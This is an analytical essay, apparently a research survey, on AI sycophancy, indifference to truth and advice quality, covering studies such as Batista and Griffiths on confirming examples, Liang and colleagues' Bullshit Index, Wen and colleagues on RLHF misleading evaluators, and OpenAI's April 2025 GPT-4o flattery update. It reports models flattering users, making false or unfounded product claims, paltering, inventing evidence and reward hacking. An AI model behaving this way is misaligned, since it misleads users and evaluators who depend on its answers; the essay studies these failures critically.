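Two hundred people then discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, each with one of the personas. On average, they rated the objective persona 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one. The objective persona also scored lower than the default on satisfaction (3.76 against 4.41) and trust (3.73 against 4.26). Neither sycophantic persona did significantly better than the default, perhaps because the default was already agreeable enough.

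The ratings show that an assistant's popularity is a poor guide to whether it sticks to a correct answer. If developers train models on such ratings, they may be rewarding agreement. The ratings don't show that people prefer falsehoods, because the researchers measured accuracy on one task and approval on another, and nobody in the discussions chose between a right answer and a pleasant one. The personas differed in warmth as well as agreement, so people may have disliked the way the objective persona disagreed rather than the disagreement itself. If so, disagreeing more politely would close the gap without reducing accuracy.

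People changed their opinions about equally often with all four personas. This offers limited reassurance, because sycophancy would be expected to harden an opinion more than change it. Opinions moved further from neutral in 19% of discussions with the objective persona and in 26% to 28% of those with the others. Confidence fell more often with the objective persona than with the default, though the overall differences in this measure were not quite significant after correction for the number of tests. With about 50 people per persona, the study could easily have missed moderate effects. In a separate task, 198 people revised emails using the personas' feedback, and the quality of the final drafts didn't differ detectably between personas. The emails were simple, so honest criticism may not have had much to improve.

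### Why agreement can mislead a careful reasoner

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that vanity, the obvious explanation for why sycophancy works, isn't needed. Even someone who weighs evidence perfectly will go wrong if the examples he gets are based on his own hypothesis and he treats them as independent evidence about the world.

Let p(h) be the probability that a user gives to a hypothesis h. He tells the chatbot one hypothesis, h\*, and the analysis assumes that he picks it in proportion to his beliefs, so that he names a hypothesis he finds 70% likely 70% of the time. An unbiased chatbot would reply with an example d from the real world. A sycophantic one replies with an example of the sort one would expect if h\* were true, which means that it draws d from p(d | h\*). The user doesn't know this and applies Bayes' rule in the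 ordinary way:

p(h | d) = p(d | h) × p(h) / p(d), where p(d) = Σ p(d | h′) × p(h′), summed over all hypotheses h′

To find the average result over many such users, multiply each possible outcome by how often it happens. The chatbot produces the example d with probability Σ p(d | h\*) × p(h\*), summed over the hypotheses users might name. But this is the same sum as p(d), so the two cancel:

average of p(h | d) = Σ p(d) × [p(d | h) × p(h) / p(d)] = Σ p(d | h) × p(h) = p(h)

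The sums run over all possible examples, and the last step holds because the probabilities of all the examples under h add up to 1. On average, users believe exactly what they did before the conversation. The calculation doesn't depend on the truth, so more conversation can't bring them closer to it.

Each individual, however, becomes surer. Suppose a coin is fair, and a user is evenly torn between thinking so and thinking that it lands heads 80% of the time. He mentions the second idea, and the chatbot supplies tosses to match, of which 80% are heads. Each head multiplies his odds on the biased coin by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each tail multiplies them by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. It is easier to add logarithms than to multiply, and the average gain per toss is

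0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4 ≈ 0.376 − 0.183 ≈ 0.19

in units called nats. After 20 tosses he has gained about 3.85 nats, which makes his odds e^3.85, or about 47 to 1. He is now 98% sure of something false. Twenty real tosses with ten heads would have left him with odds of about 87 to 1 that the coin is fair.

The two results are consistent. Of 100 users who start out undecided, about 50 will mention the biased coin and 50 the fair one, and each group will end up nearly certain of the coin it mentioned. The average belief that the coin is biased is still 50%, as it would be for any coin.

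The user's only mistake is about where the examples came from. If he knew that the chatbot would have produced the same tosses whatever the coin was like, he would give them no weight, for the same reason that Goldman gives none to the guru's follower. So a reader can protect himself without becoming a better reasoner, by asking whether he would have got the same examples if he had been wrong. He often won't know, but even a suspicion that he would have should make him give the examples less weight.

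Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Participants saw 2, 4, 6 and had to find the rule behind the numbers, which was that all three are even. In each of three rounds, they stated a hypothesis and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Between rounds, a chatbot running GPT-5.1 gave them another set of three numbers. Most people start with a rule that is too narrow, such as "each number goes up by 2". A chatbot can support that guess with 8, 10, 12 or disprove it with 2, 8, 14, since both sets obey the true rule.

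| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sets of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's hypothesis | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the person's hypothesis | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing examples | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The default chatbot had much the same effect as one instructed to give confirming examples. People who got random examples found the rule five times as often as people with the default chatbot, a difference far too large to be chance. The success rates with confirming and contradicting examples, 8.4% and 14.1%, were not significantly different. A fifth group used a chatbot instructed to praise their thinking but given no instructions about examples, and 11.8% of them found the rule. Confirming examples may therefore do more damage than praise, though the experiment wasn't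 designed to compare the two.

Even with random examples, 70% of people missed the rule. The examples mainly showed people that they were wrong, which explains the large fall in confidence. Some of the benefit may be overstated, because 16% of that group never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those who got confirming examples.

The default chatbot's behaviour may not come from a tendency to please. Someone who states a hypothesis and waits for an example may seem to be asking for one that fits, and Batista and Griffiths list this among the possible causes. The effect on the user is the same either way. The puzzle is also abstract, takes about five minutes and involves no personal stakes. People who ask about a marriage or a business plan already have strong views, and may know facts that a chatbot's examples can't easily outweigh.

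Every set of numbers in the experiment obeyed the true rule, so the examples misled people much as accurate but one-sided claims do. In the same way, a man who asks whether his business idea is good may get five true stories about similar firms that succeeded and none about firms that failed.

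## Indifference to truth and training for approval

The sycophantic chatbot in Batista and Griffiths's analysis would supply the same coin tosses whatever the coin was like. People can also say things without caring whether they are true. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called this "bullshit" in *On Bullshit*, a 1986 essay republished as a short book in 2005.

### Lying and bullshitting

A liar wants his listener to believe something he himself thinks is false, so he has to consider what is true. A bullshitter speaks without considering whether what he says is true. For example, a student who discusses a novel in a seminar without having read it wants to sound well read, and he chooses his remarks for that purpose, whether or not they are right.

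The student is still hiding his purpose. He pretends to be telling the class about the novel when he is trying to influence what they think of him. In a passage that Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes, Frankfurt writes that the bullshitter may not deceive us about the facts, or about what he takes them to be, but necessarily tries to deceive us about "his enterprise".

Some of the student's remarks may be correct, but they are still bullshit. "Bullshit" describes how a speaker comes to say something, whereas "hallucination" describes the result. So nobody can identify bullshit by checking a single sentence, because they would also have to know whether the student would have said the same thing about a different novel.

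### Whether a program can be indifferent

In 2024 three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, argued that ChatGPT produces bullshit in Frankfurt's sense. They call bullshit "hard" if the speaker intends to mislead the audience about what he is up to, as the student does, and "soft" if he is indifferent to truth but has no such intention.

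"ChatGPT is Bullshit" argues firmly that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, which is text produced without concern for truth. If ChatGPT has no intentions, it can't intend to convey truths. If it does have intentions, they come from its design, and the paper argues that its designers aimed for convincing text rather than accurate text. The paper is more tentative about hard bullshit, which is meant to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims. ChatGPT's function is to imitate a human speaker, and if a function can count as an intention, ChatGPT intends to pass for someone with beliefs and aims of its own.

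The argument for soft bullshit would also apply to a pocket calculator, which has no intention to convey truths, yet nobody would call "7 × 8 = 56" bullshit. Hicks and colleagues consider a similar objection about rocks, which don't care about truth either, and reply that ChatGPT at least produces text that looks like statements. But a calculator does that too. Its output isn't bullshit because engineers built it so that what it displays depends on the right answer. Developers of language models also aim for more than convincing text. For example, they train models on mathematics and programming problems and reward the answers that turn out to be right.

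Other critics think the word is out of place. *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, published in Times Higher Education, argues that the charge misunderstands both the philosophy and the technology. It points out that Frankfurt's project was a moral one. If so, the student is at fault because he could have cared about the truth and didn't, and it makes little sense to blame a program in the same way. The article's author also wrote a rebuttal in the journal that had published Hicks's paper.

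*Chatbot apologies* (2025) limits the charge of bullshit differently. Frankfurt had assertions in mind, and the paper argues that chatbots can't make genuine ones. It adds that we don't expect apologies to track the truth as assertions should. A chatbot's "I'm sorry" is therefore not bullshit in Frankfurt's exact sense, though one could widen the definition to include it.

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) describes a user asking a commercial model for the time in Tokyo. The model replied that it was 3:47 pm, then apologised and agreed when the user pointed out that it had no access to the current time. DeVilling thinks we can call the first reply bullshit without supposing that the model has a mind, because the indifference to truth lies in its training. RLHF rewards answers that people find helpful, fluent and polite, and so, he argues, "truth carries no gradient". This goes too far,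 since raters do reward truth when they recognise it. His point holds best for questions that raters can't check.

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) treat AI systems as agents that can bullshit in Frankfurt's full sense. They infer a model's "effective intent" from the outcomes it favours and its "effective belief" from how it represents the facts internally. Philosophers may well reject both terms, but a reader needs to know whether a model's answers change when the facts change. That question doesn't require attributing intent or belief to the model, just as we can ask whether a thermometer's reading changes with the temperature without assuming the thermometer has beliefs.

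### The Bullshit Index

Liang and colleagues propose a way to measure indifference. For each statement, they ask the model a yes-or-no question and take the probability it gives to "yes" as its belief, p, a number from 0 to 1. They then look at what it tells the user, and set y at 1 if it claims that the statement is true and 0 if it claims that it is false. The Bullshit Index (BI) is

BI = 1 − |r|, where r = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ × √(q(1 − q))

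Here μ₁ is the average belief in the statements the model affirms, μ₀ the average belief in those it denies, σ the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and q the share of statements it affirms. The correlation between beliefs and claims, r, runs from −1 to 1.

Take four statements in which a model has beliefs of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. The standard deviation is about 0.354. The index then depends on which of the statements the model affirms:

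| Statements affirmed | μ₁ | μ₀ | r | BI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| All four | 0.50 | none | undefined | undefined |

A model that affirms what it believes and one that affirms the opposite both score 0.01, though r is positive for the first and negative for the second. The scores should match because Frankfurt's liar pays as much attention to the truth as an honest man does.

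The last row is a more serious problem. A salesman who says yes to every question, whatever he believes, is a very clear case of indifference, but the formula gives him no score because he has denied nothing. It also doesn't account for "I don't know", which is the honest answer when a belief is near 0.5. And a correlation of 0 doesn't prove that belief made no difference. In the third row, the model affirms exactly the two statements on which its belief is most extreme, but the index measures only whether the model tends to affirm more, or less, as belief rises.

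The index compares a model's claims with its beliefs, not with the facts. A model that assigned a high probability to a wrong title for Kalai's dissertation, and then stated that title, would count as sincere. The beliefs are also hard to measure. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that these probabilities may not fully capture a model's uncertainty, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that a model's confidence in an answer changes by many points depending on whose answer it appears to be.

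The paper's scores for two commercial models, 0.952 for GPT-4o mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o, are close to total indifference, but they need particular care. The researchers included only cases in which the model's instructions contained something unfavourable about a product, such as that a fund was risky, and checked whether the model disclosed it. If the model believed nearly all of these statements, its beliefs hardly varied, so there was little for its claims to correlate with. The printed correlations, −0.48 and −0.13, also don't match the scores, since the formula would give indices of 0.52 and 0.87. A misplaced decimal point in each correlation would explain the mismatch.

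### A shop assistant trained to please

The paper's main experiment is more informative. It uses a simulated shop in which a customer sees the prices of three products and asks which of them has a certain feature. The assistant can see the product details. The researchers took the cheapest product and varied what the details said about the feature. They then compared two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after RLHF that rewarded customers' immediate satisfaction. The table shows how often Llama-3-8b claimed that the cheapest product had the feature:

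| What the product details said | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| It has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| It lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Llama-2-7b changed in much the same way. Its rate of false or unfounded claims rose from 22.3% to 79.1% when the relevant details were missing and from 18.8% to 70.9% when they were unfavourable.

Suppose a customer thinks there is a 50% chance that a product has a certain feature. Before the training, a "yes" from Llama-3-8b should have raised his confidence to 88%. After the training, a "yes" should raise it to only 59%. That is still slightly more than 50%, so the claim that the model became "largely indifferent" to the truth is a little strong.

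The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues conclude that the training left the model's beliefs largely unchanged but made what it told customers depend less on them. In one example, a customer needs a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine dust. Before the training, the assistant correctly recommended a $302 vacuum, the cheaper of the two that had one. Afterwards it recommended a $268 vacuum, saying it "may meet your requirement", although the product details didn't specify its filter.

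We can't infer from these results how often current assistants mislead people, because both models are small and long out of date, and they were playing shop assistants. The reward also did little to discourage false claims. A customer who can see only the price can't mark down a false "yes", because he gives his rating before the vacuum cleaner arrives. If customers had given their ratings a month after the purchase, the models would presumably have learned to behave differently.

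The researchers also counted four kinds of misleading language:

- **Empty rhetoric** is fluent wording that adds no substance.
- **Weasel words** are vague qualifiers that avoid a firm claim.
- **Paltering** is the use of true statements to mislead, as when a salesman praises a fund's past returns and leaves out its risks.
- **Unverified claims** are confident statements without evidence.

All four became more common after RLHF. The paper reports increases of 27% to 58% in the shop, but only 4% to 10% in two other sets of questions, one on products and services and the other on politics. In the shop, paltering was also associated with worse purchases, even though a customer who checked each sentence of such an answer would find nothing false. This association became nearly twice as strong after RLHF, which made paltering the most harmful of the four.

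However, people hardly agree on which answers contain these faults. The researchers used a language model, o3-mini, to count the faults, and compared its judgments with those of 1,200 people, with ten people judging each answer for each fault. Agreement among the people, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.03 (for weasel words) to 0.18, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model matched the majority's verdict 70% to 90% of the time, but with so little agreement between individuals, the majority's verdict is weak evidence that an answer does or doesn't contain a fault.

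In a second check, another 300 people read the model's verdicts and reasons, and 89% to 96% of their judgements agreed with the model's. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the verdict first probably influenced these people. The figures on product features are more reliable. A model read the assistant's replies there too, but it only had to report what the assistant had claimed, and the researchers knew what was in the product details.

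### Whether RLHF teaches models to mislead

The customers in Liang's study couldn't see the facts. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing even to people who can check them. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

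The researchers trained models of about 7 billion parameters and had people judge the output from before and after RLHF. For the reading task, they hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, who had the passage in front of them and three minutes per question. For the programs, ten students with experience of Python had ten minutes each and could run their own tests. The false positive rate is how often people accepted an output that was wrong:

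| Task and source of the reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgements of such arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The increases in the first and last rows, 24.1 and 18.3 percentage points, are the paper's headline results. The models became barely more accurate, but people approved of their output more often in all three cases.

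Wen and colleagues compared wrong answers from before and after RLHF. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but after RLHF the invented evidence was more relevant and the arguments no longer contradicted themselves. One answer cited made-up statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and the evaluator wrote that they showed the answer was correct. The wrong programs were harder to read after RLHF and more often passed every test the evaluator thought to run.

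In 2026 Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll published a critique in ICLR Blogposts, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They had meant to build on the original experiment, but noticed that their copy of the trained reading model gave the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of its answers.

The cause was in the code, which cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens before RLHF training, although the passages averaged about 5,000. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and it judged that 86% to 88% of them no longer contained enough to settle the question. The reward models weren't given the passages at all. So the model being trained usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward models couldn't have recognised it, which meant that training could only teach the model to sound right.

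They then repeated the training with the reward model that had learned from general chat preferences. This time they used a newer model, Llama 3.1, gave both sides the full passage and had the model reason before it answered. The original experiment had found no gain in accuracy, but here it rose from 49% to 72% (36% to 70% in an appendix). When they shortened the passage again but kept their other changes, the model learned little.

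The critique blames the missing text for all the "reward hacking" it observed, meaning that the reward rose while accuracy fell. Its own results don't quite support this, because the newer model didn't show that pattern even when the text was cut again. The change of model or of instructions must have mattered too.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll also didn't repeat the human study, the reading experiment behind the 24.1-point figure or the training on programs. The code had also cut the descriptions of about a third of the programming problems, though they think this is less likely to explain most of the programming result. No person judged the repaired model's answers, so we don't know how convincing its remaining errors were.

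Even if those errors were as convincing as the ones in the original study, readers might have gained overall, because there would be many fewer errors. At 49% accuracy, with people accepting 46.7% of wrong answers, about 24% of all answers would be both wrong and accepted. At 72% accuracy, with people accepting 70.2% of wrong answers, that share would be about 20%.

Wen and colleagues replied that many developers lack the resources to train on long texts and that popular training software often cuts them short. They had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. They maintain that the deception was unintended, but accept that where to draw the line is debatable.

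The reply's point about busy raters has some force, because raters do approve answers they haven't checked. But it doesn't justify hiding the passage from the model that had to answer, and the paper should have mentioned both choices. The reading experiment still supports a narrower conclusion, that training for approval produces better arguments for wrong answers when neither the model nor its judge has the information needed to find the right one. Liang's shop supports a similar conclusion for cases where the model has the facts but its judge can't see them. Neither study shows how often developers train assistants under such conditions.

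The critics agree that optimising for human feedback clearly creates an incentive to mislead people, and that this has already happened in products. They add that the companies in those cases had trained on feedback from users, whereas standard RLHF relies on ratings from paid annotators.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released it on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later, after users complained that it praised almost anything they wrote. OpenAI wrote on 2 May that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

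OpenAI traced the fault to several changes that had each looked useful on their own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The company believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests that could have blocked a release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update.

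This is OpenAI's own diagnosis, and outsiders can't repeat the training to confirm it. If it is right, it shows that users' approval can push a widely used assistant towards flattery, as one would expect given that people like agreement. It doesn't show that training on human ratings always does so, because another reward signal had been restraining the model. Nor does it show that the model had begun to make claims it "believed" to be false, which is what Liang and colleagues try to measure. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy to its release tests and let testers' warnings block a launch even when the ratings were good.

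## Wisdom: what good advice needs beyond true statements

A woman works full time and looks after her father, who has dementia. She asks a chatbot how she can feel less exhausted, and it recommends regular exercise, ten minutes of meditation, a gratitude journal and a fixed bedtime. Each of these helps many tired people, so a fact-checker would find nothing wrong. But she has no free hour in the day and gets up twice a night to help her father, so she would probably fail to keep up these habits and feel worse for it.

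The case is invented, but the fault is common. The University of Bath's *Why mental health advice often adds to your to-do list* (2025) describes research in which both people and chatbots were far more likely to suggest adding something than cutting something out.

### What philosophers and psychologists mean by wisdom

In Plato's *Apology*, Socrates hears that the oracle at Delphi has declared nobody wiser than he is. He questions politicians, poets and craftsmen, finds that they all think they know more than they do, and concludes that he is wiser only because he doesn't think he knows things he doesn't. The chatbot fails by this standard because it recommended a fixed bedtime without information it needed about the woman's nights, and its answer didn't acknowledge the gap. But it could appear to meet the standard just by adding "everyone's situation is different" and leaving its four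 suggestions unchanged.

Other philosophers think of wisdom as knowing how to live well, including what is worth wanting and what to give up for it. The reply treats the woman's exhaustion as a problem with her habits, when the more important question is how much care one person can give. But general knowledge about life wouldn't have helped her much either, since a chatbot could tell her that rest and family matter without helping her decide what to do on Monday.

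Aristotle's account in the *Nicomachean Ethics* deals with this better. He takes practical wisdom to be the ability to deliberate well about living well as a whole and to see what that requires in a particular case. In his example, a man who knows that light meat is easy to digest, but not which meats are light, will not make anyone healthy. Someone who knows only that chicken is good for you will do better. The chatbot has the first man's problem, because it can state the general truth that exercise relieves stress but has no information about whether this woman can leave the house.

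Aristotle also holds that nobody can be practically wise without being good. He calls someone who is skilled at reaching any goal, good or bad, merely clever. If he is right, a program presumably can't be wise, but a reader can still ask whether a wise person would give the same answer.

Psychologists have tried to break wisdom into parts that they can measure. Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, summarise seven such theories. In the one by Igor Grossmann, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo and a co-author of the paper, wise reasoning consists of intellectual humility, seeking out other people's viewpoints, bringing those viewpoints together, and recognising uncertainty and change. A later model by Grossmann and others adds a moral aim and a balance between one's own interests and other people's. The reply to the woman does badly on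 all of these:

| Part of wise reasoning | What the reply left out |
|---|---|
| Intellectual humility | That it was guessing about her days and nights |
| Other perspectives | What her father wants, and whether any relatives could help |
| Uncertainty and change | That dementia gets worse, so a routine that works in May may be impossible by autumn |
| Balancing interests | That her need for rest may conflict with her father's wish to stay at home |

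This list is more useful to a reader than the philosophers' definitions because he can look for each part in an answer. But finding them doesn't show that the answer is wise. A reply could discuss everyone's point of view at length and then recommend that she give up her job, which may be her worst option.

### The argument that AI lacks metacognition

Johnson and his co-authors, who include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Melanie Mitchell, think AI systems most lack metacognition, the ability to monitor and adjust one's own thinking. They argue that we would need only calculation, not wisdom, if every problem had a correct answer and we had the information to find it. But some problems involve values that can't be measured on a common scale, such as a father's comfort and a daughter's career. In others, the decision will change what the person wants, or nobody can list the possible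 outcomes, let alone give them probabilities.

People handle such problems with fairly simple strategies, such as rules of thumb and stories about how things might turn out. These strategies often conflict. The woman would carry on if she followed "put family first", but stop if she followed "you can't help others if you're worn out". Johnson and colleagues therefore argue that a wise person also needs ways of managing the strategies: getting the information they require, choosing between them when they conflict, and checking the result for signs that something has gone wrong. In one of their examples, a world-class cardiologist consults a much more junior colleague who knows more about a patient's history. She does this because she recognises what she is missing, not because of her knowledge of hearts.

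On this view, language models have plenty of strategies but manage them badly. They invent answers when they should admit ignorance, and misjudge their own abilities and the strength of their evidence. The case of the tired woman fits this view. Most assistants could write a sensible page about sharing the care of a parent with dementia. The missing step was noticing that they needed to ask about her circumstances. Johnson and colleagues expect that better metacognition would make AI more robust in unfamiliar situations, easier to understand, more cooperative and safer.

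Some of the paper's evidence has aged since its last revision in May 2025. Gemini 4 Argon's low hallucination rate is real progress in admitting ignorance, although declining a trivia question is easier than noticing what a stranger has left out of her story. The discrimination gap that Steyvers and colleagues found also complicates the diagnosis, because it suggests that part of the problem was that models didn't express information about reliability that they already had.

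A more serious objection is that metacognition may not be enough. A skilled fraudster is clever in Aristotle's sense. He knows what he doesn't know, sees things from his victim's point of view, adapts when circumstances change and checks his plan before he acts. Johnson and colleagues point out that people with wise metacognition tend to be more cooperative and more concerned for the common good, and suggest that wise AI might be too. But this is a correlation among humans, who share emotions and grow up among other people, and it may not hold for AI. The paper also lists as an open question whether someone could use wise AI for malicious ends.

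Because people disagree about values, Johnson and colleagues would rather give AI the right strategies than the "right" values. But the two are probably not so easy to separate, because a system can't balance the woman's rest against her father's wishes without some standard for how much each matters.

Johnson and colleagues admit that wisdom is hard to test, since a test must describe a situation in detail and judge the reasoning as well as the result. They suggest starting with tasks from psychology in which people write their reflections on a dilemma and raters score them. A language model might do well on these tasks because its training text contains many examples of humble, balanced prose. To check for this, researchers could change an important fact in the dilemma and see whether the model's recommendation changes. Even then, they think that no test can replace experience of how a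 system behaves in the real world.

### Whether readers can recognise wise advice

People who compare advice from AI and from humans often prefer the AI's. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took 50 posts from r/getdisciplined, a Reddit forum for help with self-discipline. For each post they collected the most popular reply, another highly rated reply, and replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5. The 161 raters worked in jobs that involve giving advice, such as teaching, human resources, counselling and personal training, and didn't know who had written each reply. They rated the models' replies as more effective, clearer, more supportive and better tailored to the person. They also ranked the models' replies above the forum's best replies, and by a wider margin when asked to imagine the person following the advice for several months.

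GPT-4o scored slightly better than the newer GPT-5 on nearly every item. Kumar and colleagues conclude from this that progress on general benchmarks doesn't automatically produce better advice. But the difference between the two models in the rankings could be due to chance, so the safer conclusion is that GPT-5 showed no improvement.

A second study, with 49 raters, is a reason for caution about what such rankings reward. The researchers had a language model revise the most popular forum replies, and the revised replies ranked highest for overall quality. Their average length grew from 113 words to 317. When the model had to follow suggestions from the first study's raters and keep to roughly the original length, its replies averaged 120 words and ranked last. The content differed too, so length may not be the reason. But if raters do reward thoroughness, they will tend to prefer replies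 that give a tired woman seven suggestions instead of four.

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with a stronger human adviser, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the New York Times column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found GPT-4o's more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus urged caution about such results in Scientific American because the column's questions are so difficult.

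Some of those columns may also have been in GPT-4o's training text. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) avoided this problem in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* by using 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published after GPT-4's release. They also showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies so that it would write in a similar style. Readers who didn't know the source chose GPT-4's advice 57% of the time. A small panel of academics and clergy chose it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them made this comparison, too few to tell whose advice such experts prefer.

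Knowing who wrote the advice also affected people's preferences. In a further experiment, Meincke and colleagues asked people whose advice they would want before they had seen any, and 73% chose a human expert. Among people who read both replies, 53% preferred Appiah's when the authors were named and 46% did when they were not. Most of the initial reluctance to choose AI advice therefore disappeared once people could read it.

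Style may explain part of the models' success in such comparisons. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated explanations of why certain acts were right or wrong, and they rated GPT-4's higher than those of undergraduates. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the models' perceived superiority to style. The question put to readers may matter too. In experiments reported in *A moral Turing test* (Google DeepMind, 2026), people said how much they agreed with justifications by humans and models, and they showed no overall preference for either.

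### Why ratings measure perceived wisdom

None of these raters followed the advice they judged, and none could ask the person with the problem for details missing from the question. Suppose two chatbots answer the tired woman. One sends the warm, well-organised list, and the other asks who is with her father at night. A rater who has seen only her question may well prefer the list, and the score will be the same whether she recovers or collapses a month later. To find out whether raters recognise wise advice, researchers would need to measure separately how the advice worked out and check whether highly rated advice did better. Kumar and colleagues say they measured perceived quality, not changes in behaviour or well-being.

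Asking academics and clergy about moral dilemmas is reasonable, because these dilemmas have no answer key and the considered opinion of informed people is arguably the best standard available. This defence is weaker for practical advice, where someone can later find out whether the woman is sleeping.

A more recent experiment measured people's decisions as well as their opinions. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. After exclusions, 572 participants remained, including the human advisers.

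| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Another participant | No adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average donation | £25.80 | £28.30 | £30.40 |
| Adviser's average words per conversation | 525 | 65 | – |
| Conversations in which the adviser affirmed the person's actions | 87% | 47% | – |

People rated the AI 0.98 standard deviations more rational than the human advisers and 0.92 more trustworthy. By the usual rough conversion, a randomly picked AI adviser would seem more trustworthy than a human one about 74 times in 100. But donations didn't differ significantly between the three groups.

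The advice may still have affected donations. People who talked to ChatGPT gave £4.60 less on average than people without an adviser, and the reported test result implies a 95% confidence interval from about £10 less to £1 more, so the AI could have reduced giving by as much as a third. A larger donation also isn't necessarily wiser, since someone in debt may have good reason to keep the money. The experiment does show that people can think far more highly of one adviser than another without making very different decisions.

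Maier and colleagues offer a partial explanation. They think the model accommodated the user's point of view in conversation. When they asked it to make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 trials. In conversation, when it named a figure, it suggested about £37 on average, almost the same as the human advisers' £36. That could be sensitivity to what the person can afford, or the habit of validation that makes models side with users in quarrels. The human advisers were also a weak comparison, because they were strangers who wrote very little, and only 64% of the people they advised believed they were talking to a human.

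### Taking moral advice on trust

Suppose a chatbot tells the woman she should move her father into a care home, and she does it only because the chatbot said so. Many philosophers think something is missing even if the advice is right.

In a well-known 2009 defense of this view, Alison Hills argues that acting well requires doing the right thing for the reasons that make it right. This takes moral understanding, which is more than knowing what is right. Someone who understands why an act is right can explain it in her own words and work out what to do in a similar case that differs in an important detail. Being told what is right can give a person a true belief, or even knowledge, but not this ability. So a person who merely defers to an adviser falls short of acting well, however reliable the adviser is.

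The argument concerns moral conclusions, so the woman can still take it on trust that care homes cost a certain amount or that dementia usually gets worse, just as most of us trust physicists about the phases of matter. It also allows her to take advice. If the chatbot points out that her father is no longer safe alone and she sees for herself why that matters, she is acting on that reason and not on the chatbot's authority.

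Defenders of moral deference reply that other things matter besides the agent's understanding. Her father needs to be safe, whether or not she can explain why the move is right. And someone who knows that anger or self-interest is distorting his judgement may show concern for doing right by relying on a friend who sees more clearly. Hills can accept that deferring is better than acting wrongly and still say it isn't ideal. Her argument then shows that deference has a drawback, which may sometimes be worth accepting.

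Understanding can also come after someone has accepted a claim on trust. A man who takes a friend's word that he treated his brother badly may think back over the quarrel and gradually see how he did. Trusting his friend is a good start, provided he keeps thinking.

These replies assume that the adviser is reliable on moral questions, which is hard to establish for a chatbot. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* discusses MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist's verdicts on difficult cases. It couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so at best it approximated the one who had trained it. A language model learns from a vast number of people who disagree, and users can't easily tell whose moral judgement they are accepting. *Limitations of Computational Morality* notes that proposals for artificial moral experts also assume that moral expertise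 exists and can be put into a machine. For these reasons, a reader who rejects Hills's argument may still decline to defer to a chatbot.

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports experiments on whether people defer to a chatbot's advice about moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, a man has agreed to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200 and then finds that he could get $300 online. In the third experiment, 663 people in Britain answered a dilemma, read a chatbot's recommendation to take the selfish option, and answered again. The recommendation came with good reasons, a neutral summary of the situation, or absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated.

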